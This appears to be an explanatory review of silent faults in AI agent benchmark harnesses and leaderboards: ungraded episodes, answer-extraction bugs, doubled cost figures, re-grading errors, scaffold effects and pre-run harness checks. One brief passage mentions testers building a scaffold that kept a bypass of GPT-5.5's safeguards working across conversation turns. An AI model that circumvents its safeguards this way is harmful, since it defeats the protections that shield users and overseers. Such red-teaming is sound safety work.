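A published figure can be wrong even if the model, the environment and the servers all worked. After the agent finishes, the harness may fail to start the grader, misread the answer, or store the wrong verdict, transcript or cost. Months later, someone may introduce errors by re-grading the stored transcript with newer code.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked several of these steps on two public leaderboards: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the source of the airline transcripts mentioned earlier, and the τ²-bench leaderboard. Liu did this without running an agent, by recomputing figures from the transcripts and logs that both projects had released.

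### Episodes that never reach the grader

HAL ran the airline tasks of τ-bench with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling scaffold and HAL's all-purpose Generalist. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 scores 54% with Tool-Calling and 20% with the Generalist. A reader could easily conclude that using an all-purpose scaffold greatly lowers accuracy.

τ-bench runs its grader only when an episode formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist runs its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Unless it has already transferred the customer, the stop marker usually never arrives. The grader then doesn't run, and HAL stores a score of zero.

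Liu found that 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes were graded, but only 51% of the Generalist's. Every ungraded episode counted as a failure, so the Generalist could not have averaged more than 51% even if it had completed every task. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agents had not run out of steps.

Liu graded the missing episodes by replaying the agents' recorded tool calls in a clean environment and applying the benchmark's own rule. The comparison covered nine models and the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, closing a 13-point gap between the scaffolds. Tool-Calling's scores, shown here after the same re-grading, changed by at most 2.5 points.

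| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist as published | Generalist with every episode graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

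The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, but by 3 points or less with five of those seven. The largest remaining gap is 11 points, with o3. With about 40 episodes per scaffold, the standard error of that gap is also about 11 points.

Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged, even if it did nothing. The same rule applies to both scaffolds, so the comparison is fair, but the extra passes are weak evidence that the Generalist did the work. On tasks that require a change to the database, its success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Liu found 23 ungraded episodes that passed on these tasks, and in every one the agent had made the required change itself, so HAL had stored some completed tasks as failures.

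On episodes that HAL had already graded, the replay reproduced the stored verdict 97% of the time for Tool-Calling and 84% for the Generalist. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, the original grader had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so the corrected scores probably understate the Generalist's performance.

### Finding the answer in a reply

On tests with short answers, the grader has to find the answer in the model's output before checking it. Programmers often do this with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for.

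*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared several frameworks for building agents, including CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. On two-option questions about facts such as how AI models work, CrewAI appeared to lead the Agents SDK by 48 percentage points. The scoring program had a fallback pattern that accepted any capital letter standing alone, so when a reply began "I can determine that...", it took the pronoun "I" as the answer.

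The fault affected the two frameworks very differently because replies from the Agents SDK averaged 765 characters, while CrewAI's were usually a single letter. After Gringras restricted the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap shrank to 15 points. Gringras attributes the remaining gap to differences in how the replies were formatted. Even the repaired pattern could misread some replies, because "A" is both a valid option and an English word.

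Gringras's main experiment used a safer program, which accepted only the letters offered as options for each question. It could still extract the wrong letter from replies by Meta's Llama 4, which tends to discuss the options before choosing, so the first one it mentions may not be its answer. When Gringras took the last valid answer in each reply, Llama 4's score on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores barely changed.

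A second fault in the framework comparison made the models look biased. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the unbiased choice is an option such as "Not answerable". Four models in three frameworks never chose it. Gringras read the prompts and found that the program had left out the answer options, which BBQ stores separately from the questions. No framework could have scored above zero on this measure, but the scores could easily have been reported as evidence that agent frameworks make models more biased.

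Singh found an answer-extraction fault in the evaluation harness lm_eval. Its school mathematics test has two filters for extracting answers, and the strict one requires four hash signs followed by a number. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct often wrote "#### $18", which the strict filter rejected because of the dollar sign. That filter discarded 617 of 1,000 replies, including 336 with the correct answer.

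Grading the same replies with a more flexible rule raised the model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. On the smaller set of 200 problems described earlier, the strict filter lowered the score from 57.5% to 12.0%. All 91 verdicts that changed went from right to wrong. Another model with the same mathematical ability that left out the dollar sign could appear more than 30 points better under the strict filter.

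Evaluators also need a rule for replies that contain no recognisable answer. Gringras tested Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. On multiple-choice safety questions, Gemini scored 1.6 points lower with ReAct than without it when replies with no recognisable answer counted as failures, and 0.6 points higher when they were excluded. Either rule is defensible, but readers can't interpret such a small difference without knowing which one the evaluators used.

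### Comparing the answer with the key

A grader can find the right text and still judge it wrongly. Daniel Kang's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, which tests agents on websites. An agent had to calculate how long a route would take and answered "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. Kang and colleagues found severe problems in 8 of 10 popular agent benchmarks.

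HAL's own *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. These are faults in the benchmark, so they remain even when the harness runs correctly. At least 15 of the 41 tasks in Liu's comparison must be among the 24, because the comparison leaves out only nine tasks. Liu's corrections show the grades the benchmark's rule would have given if the grader had always run, but that rule is itself wrong on some tasks.

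The grading method also matters when there is no single correct text. Gringras used a language model to judge whether other models had refused harmful requests. If a simpler program had searched the replies for words typical of refusals instead, four of Gringras's five exploratory findings would have been false, reversed or overstated.

### Failures stored as successes

An evaluation can record the wrong verdict even after computing the right one. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a 3,700-line harness they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research, with one part written in Python and the other in Go. One part computed the correct verdict, but a default value in the other replaced it, so the database recorded every failed script as a success.

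Gilda and Gilda tested the individual functions and the two parts working together, but neither set of tests revealed this fault, and the output looked normal. They found it only by examining the database in detail.

This fault raised scores, whereas HAL's missing grades lowered them, and it helped the agents that failed most. Suppose one agent's scripts fail on 30% of tasks and another's fail on 5%. If each failure should count against the agent, the fault raises the first score by up to 30 points and the second by up to 5. It could hide most of the difference between a good agent and a poor one.

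Gilda and Gilda changed the format of their stored results 13 times in five weeks, each time because their analysis needed a field that the harness had not saved. If results have no version number, an analysis program can combine records from two formats without anyone noticing that the same field means something different in each.

Stored records can also reveal earlier mistakes if they contain enough detail. Gringras excluded 2,000 records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Another 66 records, for GPT-5.2, contained the prompt for a different question. Nobody could have found either problem from a file with only a model label and a verdict.

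A suspicious score can come from the agent's behavior rather than a fault in the evaluation. Gilda and Gilda suspected the harness when results kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known score. The results stopped there because the agent kept choosing the same embedding model (a component that turns text into numbers), which limited how well its solutions could perform.

### The grader's actions in the agent's transcript

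τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. The environment records the agent's and the grader's actions in one list, and HAL stored that whole list as the agent's actions.

The bug report mentioned earlier counted only records with the reference solution at the end. Liu's later analysis also found 73 Generalist records with it only in the middle, which brought the total to 68% of 2,334 records. The solution ends up in the middle when the Generalist transfers a customer to a human, because the grader runs immediately and the scaffold then sends its closing message. A researcher who removes the reference solution only from the end of each record will miss these copies.

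This fault did not change HAL's published success rates, but it made the transcripts unreliable. Liu replayed the stored actions from records whose reference solution had at least two actions, not counting those that end the conversation. The result matched the stored verdict in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

These transcripts could badly mislead anyone studying why agents fail. An agent that did nothing may appear to have taken every correct step and then failed for no visible reason. A model trained on the transcripts would also be trained partly on the reference solutions.

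### Costs counted twice

HAL publishes the cost of each run because a slightly better agent may not be worth a much higher price. To calculate the cost, HAL's harness uses a tracing library, which records each call between pieces of software. When a general-purpose wrapper calls a provider's own software, the library can record two calls for a single reply, one inside the other. The harness added the tokens from both.

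HAL reported exactly twice the true usage in 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked, and the correct amount in 46. Over all the runs Liu could compare, the reported cost was 36.5% too high.

HAL doubled the costs of some runs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, so the error could have changed the ranking by cost. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, all ten runs with the simplest scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two scaffolds were listed at about double their correct cost. A reader could have greatly overestimated the cost of the more complex scaffolds.

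One of the doubled figures was for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort and the Tool-Calling scaffold. HAL lists this run at $149.98, but it actually cost $74.99. HAL lists the same model and scaffold without high effort at $69.78. If that figure is correct, high effort added about $5 to the cost, not the roughly $80 difference between the listed figures.

According to Liu, HAL's developers had removed duplicate calls when preparing transcripts for their own analysis, but the program that calculated the costs did not remove them.

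### Grading old transcripts with new code

Benchmark maintainers improve their graders, but old scores stay on the leaderboard. τ²-bench has a command that re-grades saved transcripts with the current code, so old and new results can be compared. Liu ran it on public transcripts with four versions of the software and found a different problem in each of three sets of tasks.

On the banking tasks, the new grader worked and the maintainers had announced the change. They warned that scores from before and after version 1.0.1 were not comparable, and published both sets. In the episodes that Liu re-graded, no success became a failure. The change still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 possible pairs among 17 leaderboard entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The new scores are presumably more accurate, but a table that mixed old and new scores would show false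 differences.

In version 1.0.0, the maintainers changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. They listed the changes but did not warn that new scores would not be comparable with old ones. When Liu re-graded 800 older episodes, 77 verdicts changed, in both directions. The four models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

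On the telecom tasks, the command itself had a fault. These tasks have a solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The command recognizes transcripts from this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files in the benchmark's repository came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools.

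Every replayed call to one of those tools then failed. Version 1.0.1 printed a warning for each failed call but still produced a score. The new scores were 59 to 82 points lower than the originals, in one case 17% instead of 99%. Another file, recorded under the name the command recognised, kept its original score, which is strong evidence that the name check caused the drop. The original scores in the four files are unaffected unless someone grades them again.

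Copies of a benchmark in other harnesses can also differ from the official version. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of evaluations, includes a version of the τ²-bench banking tasks. Its documentation warns against comparing results directly with the official leaderboard, because agents in this version search the bank's documents with different tools.

Publishing how a change to a benchmark affects scores makes the change much easier to interpret. Terminal-Bench (2026) published success rates from before and after its version 2.1 update for the 28 tasks it changed. τ²-bench now shows results from version 2.0 separately from older results and warns readers not to compare the two.

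### What the maintainers have fixed

Liu reported the three HAL problems on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all three on their own archive, added notes dated 5 October to the leaderboard, and replied on 7 October. They explain in the notes that some costs are too high by varying amounts, and that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. They also tell users to remove the reference solution's actions from the transcripts.

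By 3 November, HAL had not changed the published numbers or recalculated the costs, and the transcripts still contained the grader's actions. HAL's developers had archived its code in July, so a full correction may never come. The notes also don't reach people who downloaded the transcripts earlier or read a copied score in another paper.

On the same date, however, the maintainers of the underlying benchmarks had not replied to Liu's reports about τ-bench and τ²-bench. An outside contributor had written a fix for the solo-mode check, but the maintainers had not added it to the software.

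Liu also posted a correction to the audit on 2 November. In the first report, Liu counted an episode as graded only if the reference solution came at the end of its record, and so missed the 73 records with the solution in the middle.

### Why each component looked reasonable

Each of these faults follows from a sensible decision. It is reasonable to grade an episode when it ends and to let a scaffold finish its own loop. These choices conflict only when the benchmark and the scaffold define the end of an episode differently. Adding up every recorded call helps avoid missing a cost, provided that no call appears twice. Running the reference solution in the real environment gives an accurate result to compare with, but that environment also keeps the list of actions that HAL archives. Tolerating failed calls during a replay keeps old transcripts usable after a tool changes, but it also lets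 a wrongly built environment go unnoticed.

A programmer reviewing any one of these components would probably have approved it. Different people often write the components at different times, and it may be nobody's job to check how they work together. *AgentSuite*, a paper on automatic benchmark auditing, reports a similar pattern in the tasks themselves. Many of the errors it describes come from mismatches between connected parts, such as the user's request and the tools.

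Time pressure makes such faults more likely. Gringras wrote the faulty scoring program after the main one and in more of a hurry, and left out the main program's check for valid letters.

### How common such errors are

Liu expects many more errors of this kind because other evaluations have the same structure. Every interactive benchmark needs a rule for when an episode ends, and each new scaffold may end episodes differently. Any harness that records calls at several levels can count them twice. Liu also found these faults in a few days, using only public files.

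This is a good reason to look for such errors, but weak evidence of how often they occur. Even if Liu had picked the two leaderboards at random, finding errors in both would still be plausible when only 22% of leaderboards had them, because the chance of picking two faulty ones would be 0.22², or about 5%. The two are also not a random sample, since both use τ-bench or its successor, and people are more likely to publish an audit that finds errors.

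Liu's sample also covers only a narrow part of HAL. HAL has nine benchmark configurations, according to *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), a separate audit that looks mainly for leaked answers. Only one of Liu's four cases, the missing grades, made published success rates wrong, and it affected one scaffold on one benchmark. The other three affected costs, transcripts or re-graded scores.

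The problem isn't limited to HAL and τ²-bench. Chen, Gringras, Singh, and Gilda and Gilda found faults in other harnesses. HAL is carefully maintained and intended partly to avoid common implementation errors. Its openness made the audit possible, whereas outsiders can't check a leaderboard that releases only its scores. Liu cites *Rollout Cards*, which found that none of 50 code repositories reported how many runs had failed or been skipped.

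The evidence therefore indicates that silent errors occur in independently written harnesses and can exceed 10 points, but it is not enough to estimate how many published scores are wrong. Liu argues that leaderboards are still useful as rough guides, since none of the four errors changes which generation of models is stronger. To estimate how common the errors are, researchers would need to audit a random sample of leaderboards and publish the results even when they find no errors.

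## Scaffold choices that favour one model without being errors

The gap between two scaffolds that Liu closed came from a grading fault, but a scaffold can also favour one model when every part of the harness works. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by about 20 points in the ReAct scaffold. With each model in its best scaffold, Opus led by about 2 points. Whether the 20-point gap is spurious depends on what the evaluators claim it shows.

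### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support:

| Claim | Setup it requires | What evaluators should report |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do a kind of task when it has the strongest credible support | The scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would choose | Why the setup is credible, and what it cost |
| One model outperforms another under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a set of standard scaffolds chosen in advance | The shared setup and its known limitations |
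| A model's safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount | The safeguards, the method of attack and its budget |

Whether a scaffold is suitable depends on the claim being made. GPT-5.5 does better in OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks when the scaffold condenses the history of a long episode so that the important details still fit in the context window. A scaffold without this feature would understate what GPT-5.5 can do, though it could still treat all models alike in a controlled comparison. A small token budget can also understate a model's ability. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its own network tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a result a lower bound.

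Claims about safeguards should be tested with a scaffold that helps the attacker. The Institute's testers used Codex to build one that kept a working bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards in place across turns of a conversation. If they had sent only simple prompts, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resist such prompts.

### One scaffold, the best scaffold or several

Epoch AI recommends comparing models with a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. One argument for this is that evaluators rarely put equal work into scaffolds for every model. Starace notes that METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. Engineers who adjust a scaffold while watching its benchmark score also risk overfitting it to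 that benchmark.

A common scaffold may suit some models better than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts a common scaffold only for ranking models within that scaffold. Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's episodes lost up to 29 points in another.

The argument for giving each model its best scaffold is that people always deploy agents with a scaffold, and a company choosing between two products wants to know how well each works in its normal setup. Epoch AI therefore recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the limits of what agents can do. OpenAI says a custom scaffold for every model and task would be ideal for this purpose but is impractical. It advises evaluators who compare models in different optimised setups to label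 the result as a comparison of whole systems.

Choosing the best existing scaffold for each model may gain little. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 practical tasks, such as updating business records. It used some of the tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then compared these choices with a single shared scaffold on the rest. The tailored choices raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points. A developer's own scaffold may not help its model much either. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Opus 5.5's success rate on 391 coding tasks was about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in two other scaffolds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

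Evaluators can also choose several scaffolds in advance and run every model in each of them. METR does this with a small set of reusable scaffolds. If evaluators chose the scaffolds after seeing the scores, they could keep only those that favoured one model.

The best argument for this approach comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed 29,923 episodes from HAL. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences the evaluators want to measure. For ranking agents, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks. For ranking the models themselves, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

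> V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit)/k)

where V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, V(fit) is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four, however many tasks the benchmark has. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

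These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. HAL's results on τ-bench's airline tasks also include the episodes that never reached the grader, so the fault Liu found probably caused some of the apparent poor fit on that benchmark.

### The objection that no setup is neutral

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) argues that choosing a setup amounts to choosing a winner. Parupudi tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 defensible setups, varying the option order, prompt format and scoring method. Depending on the setup, gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%.

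Four models came first under at least one setup. Two of them won only once each, by one and three questions. Gemma4-31b came first in 16 setups, with a median lead of about 180 questions, and qwen3-14b came first in eight, with a median lead of about 100. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to change which of these two won, whatever order the options were in. Using the same scaffold for every model therefore doesn't by itself make a comparison fair, because such a minor choice can decide the winner.

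This evidence does not come from agents, and Parupudi does not claim that agent benchmarks would behave the same way. The experiment also didn't separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Some of the variation may therefore come from fixable faults in answer extraction, like the rejected dollar signs described earlier.

Some rankings were stable across setups. Qwen3-32b scored below the smaller qwen3-4b in only one of the 26 setups, and mixtral-8x7b never scored below llama3.2-3b. Evaluators can find such stable results by varying the setup. If they use only one, they can still make a controlled comparison by naming the setup and limiting their claim to it. I think the objection holds against the common practice of declaring one model better in general from a single setup, but not against these narrower claims.

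### What happens when only the scaffold changes

According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold can move GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports effects of similar size from an experiment on 100 of the benchmark's tasks, with two runs of each combination:

| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
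|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| With retries and a compressed history | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| With self-checks and recovery from errors as well | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

Each model came first in one scaffold. But the experiment used models with similar leaderboard scores and scaffolds that differed greatly, so it was likely to find that the scaffold mattered more than the model. The changes in ranking may also be due to chance. If these agents varied between runs as much as those that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard error of a gap between two models would be about 3.4 points, and the largest gap in any row is 5 points. The improvement of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one is harder to explain by chance.

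*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The plain configuration kept the whole conversation and stopped when it filled the context window. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the model repeated a failing command. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a small window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration raised the average share of required tests that the agent repaired from 28% to 49%, and the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72.

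The second configuration's advantage depended on the size of the context window. With 43,008 tokens, it solved 87 tasks and the plain one solved 76. With 262,144 tokens, they solved 101 and 102 respectively, and the share of repaired tests differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Lewis ran each configuration once per task and tested only fairly small open models.

In the small window, the choice of configuration also changed the gap between Qwen3.8 and Devstral. Qwen3.8 solved ten more tasks in the plain configuration (32 against 22), but only one more in the other configuration (54 against 53).

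*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports much smaller effects. It compares seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source OpenCode, and reruns some model-scaffold combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, no scaffold was clearly ahead on average. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a rerun, while switching models changed 26%.

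Failing to find a leader on 45 tasks is weak evidence that there isn't one, because a test of that size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Results from four of the models on about 445 other tasks are stronger evidence. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

### How the results fit together

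These findings conflict less than they appear to, because an average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, but OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. Epoch AI's figures are the largest changes for two particular models, so they don't show that any scaffold is best overall.

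The experiments also differ in whether the agents ran into a limit. Lewis's plain configuration stopped when the small window was full, so the agent lost work it might have finished. With a large enough window, the other configuration had almost nothing left to improve on these tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tested three finished products, two of which condense a long history automatically. The third, mini-SWE-agent, doesn't, but most of the episodes that overflowed its window were on tasks the other scaffolds also failed.

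Some reported scaffold effects come partly from how evaluators connected the scaffold to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a result from *Claw-SWE-Bench* in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Differences in tools can also contribute. In Starace's experiment, the ReAct scaffold had a web browser but no text editor, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point range, from 56% to 84%, therefore reflects the tools as well as how each scaffold organises the work. That range excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault involving Anthropic's service, and it falls to 14 points if they are counted as failures.

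Without reruns, noise can also be mistaken for a scaffold's particular strengths. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that two scaffolds using a Qwen model solved almost the same number of 413 issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as on the 45 hard tasks, it would change about 54 of the 413, or roughly 27 in each direction. The two scaffolds' results may therefore differ little more than those of two runs of the same scaffold.

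The best scaffold for a model can also depend on the type of task. Yao and colleagues found that OpenCode was the best of seven scaffolds for Qwen3.8-27B on their practical tasks, but the worst of three on the larger set of coding tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ranked OpenCode first of four scaffolds across three models and six benchmarks, but the order changed with the model and the benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also reports that each model's best scaffold depended on the task, but it ran each of its 66 combinations only once.

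It is still unclear whether better models are less sensitive to the scaffold. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. Starace expected the same, but Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, varied at least as much as the other two on the harder questions.

### A working test

A difference caused by the setup is spurious for a given claim if the setup breaks a condition the claim requires. Starace's 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is genuine if the claim is that GPT-5.5 does better in that ReAct scaffold. It is spurious if the claim is about the best each model can do, because that claim requires testing each model in its strongest credible setup, and a much better one was available for Opus.

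The same reasoning applies to OpenCode's lower score with Qwen3.8-27B. When a reply reached the output cap, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode episodes that ended this way failed. The resulting difference is real for someone choosing between the two products for use with this model, but OpenCode's score is too low as an estimate of how many of the tasks the model can solve with good support.

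Equal pass rates can also hide unequal token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) compared three scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero, but one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. If evaluators ran two models in scaffolds that differed this much, they could not claim to have compared the models on an equal budget, even if both solved the same number of tasks.

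A grader that never runs fails the test for any claim about how many tasks an agent completes, so the missing grades in HAL were a fault, not a scaffold choice. Whether most scaffold choices pass depends on the exact wording of the claim. Evaluators should therefore write the claim down before the run, because afterwards they could make almost any gap look genuine by narrowing the claim to fit the setup they used.

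## Testing the harness before any model is called

Once evaluators have written down the claim they want to support, they can test much of the harness without paying for any model replies. In a dry run, a script takes the agent's place and carries out actions the evaluators chose in advance. The harness sets up, grades and stores the episode as usual. Because the evaluators know what the script did, they know what the verdict should be.

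The sequence of the checks matters because a fault in an early step can make later steps fail. If the shop's database is empty, for example, every reference solution that needs an order will fail, and the evaluators may waste hours looking for a bug in the grader.

### Comparing the settings in force

Defaults and translations between providers can change settings before a request leaves the harness, so the request may not match the settings file. To see the final request without paying for a reply, evaluators can replace the function that sends it with one that writes it to a file. They can then compare two models' files line by line, checking the model name, output cap, temperature, reasoning effort, tools and complete prompt. The harness should also print any settings that aren't in the request, such as the step limit and the retry rule.

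Every difference between the requests sent to different models needs a reason. Comparing the requests in Otterson's study would have shown a cap of 16,000 tokens for Claude and no cap for GPT.

Some harnesses won't start if a file differs from its approved version. Chen translated some of the agent's documents into Chinese for one experiment, and the harness first checked that every document exactly matched either the approved translation or the English original. Otterson's program won't run an experiment unless its protocol file matches the committed copy. This kind of check prevents accidental changes, but it doesn't compare one model's requests with another's, so it didn't detect Otterson's uneven cap.

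These checks don't show what the provider does with a request. The reasoning level may still get lost on the way, as it did between OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes servers that silently drop the end of a prompt that is too long for the context window, so the model may never see the question. Evaluators can check whether their longest prompt fits the advertised window by counting its tokens, but only a real call can show whether the provider delivers that window.

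### Inspecting the starting state

Next, a script can collect every order number, file name and tool that the reference solutions use, and check that each one exists in a freshly built environment. It should also search for things that must be absent, such as later commits in a project's Git history.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which similarly requires developers to clear out everything left over from earlier tasks, keep the correct answers away from the agent, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them set up tasks.

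Looking up names can't reveal every missing piece. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer software, relied on live websites for some tasks. Those websites later changed, which broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on that group by 28 percentage points. A name lookup would have missed the problem because the websites still existed, even though page elements the grader depended on were gone.

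A tool can also be present but not work as documented. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits tools for this separately, because graders depend on them. According to the paper, the medical benchmark MedAgentBench grades a change to a record by the request the agent sent, without checking the record afterwards. If the tool failed to save the change, the agent would still pass.

### The reference solution must pass

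The harness then runs each task's reference solution as though an agent had produced it. If the solution fails, the fault may be in the environment, the tools, the grader or the solution itself. El Filali and Bedar list failing reference solutions among the common causes of misleading agent scores. This check would probably have exposed OSWorld's broken tasks, but OSWorld had no program that could solve its tasks.

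Terminal-Bench 2.0's official harness, Harbor, includes a scripted agent called Oracle that carries out the reference solutions. Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* tells users that the harness is installed correctly if these solutions run. But Harbor doesn't require new tasks to include a solution, and Oracle can't check a task without one.

The reference solution should take the same route through the harness as a real agent's work. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for construction finance, replays its solutions through the harness and grader that the models will use. All forty tasks passed, and solutions that it repeated five times passed every time. A test like this could have caught the problem behind HAL's missing grades. τ-bench's reference solutions could have passed if run directly, but a script replaying them inside the Generalist scaffold's own loop would have exited without the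 stop marker, as real agents did, and received a zero for correct work.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) sets stricter conditions for its reference solutions, which may use only the tools that agents have, must finish without a tool error, and must fit within the smallest budget under consideration. The solutions needed 10 to 18 tool calls. These conditions can expose a missing permission or a step limit that is too low, problems that a solution with special access to the database would bypass.

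A script spends no time waiting for a model, so it may finish well within a time limit that stops every real agent. A passing reference solution is also weak evidence that the grader accepts correct work in a different form, and the reference solution will pass even if the grader passes everything.

### Agents that should fail

Evaluators can find a grader that is too generous by running an agent that does nothing. When Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, the agent passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks reported for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, so the correct response leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. A second agent, which printed the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the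 shop tasks, because a few tasks are graded only on whether required text appears in the agent's messages.

These free passes can hide other faults. Suppose an agent would score 60% on the airline tasks, but a bug makes it crash before its first action in a random tenth of episodes. If the grader still runs, the agent passes 38% of the crashed episodes, so its score falls only to 57.8%. It would fall to 54% if every crash counted as a failure.

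In the code repository for its *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, UIUC Kang Lab announces a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38%. τ-bench's developer, Sierra, has since added fixes from users to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the 24 airline tasks with known problems, but its stated reasons do not include free passes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) still found that an empty transcript passes 5 of 115 shop tasks under the original benchmark's official grader. Evaluators should therefore run the do-nothing agent on the exact version they plan to use.

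A do-nothing agent's result is easier to interpret if evaluators first list the tasks that require no change to the database and no particular text. The agent should pass exactly those tasks. These passes reveal a weakness in the benchmark, and under the checklist, developers should publish the scores of such trivial agents. A pass on any other task points to a fault in the grader or the harness. If the agent scores 0% when 38% of the tasks are on the list, its episodes may not be reaching the grader.

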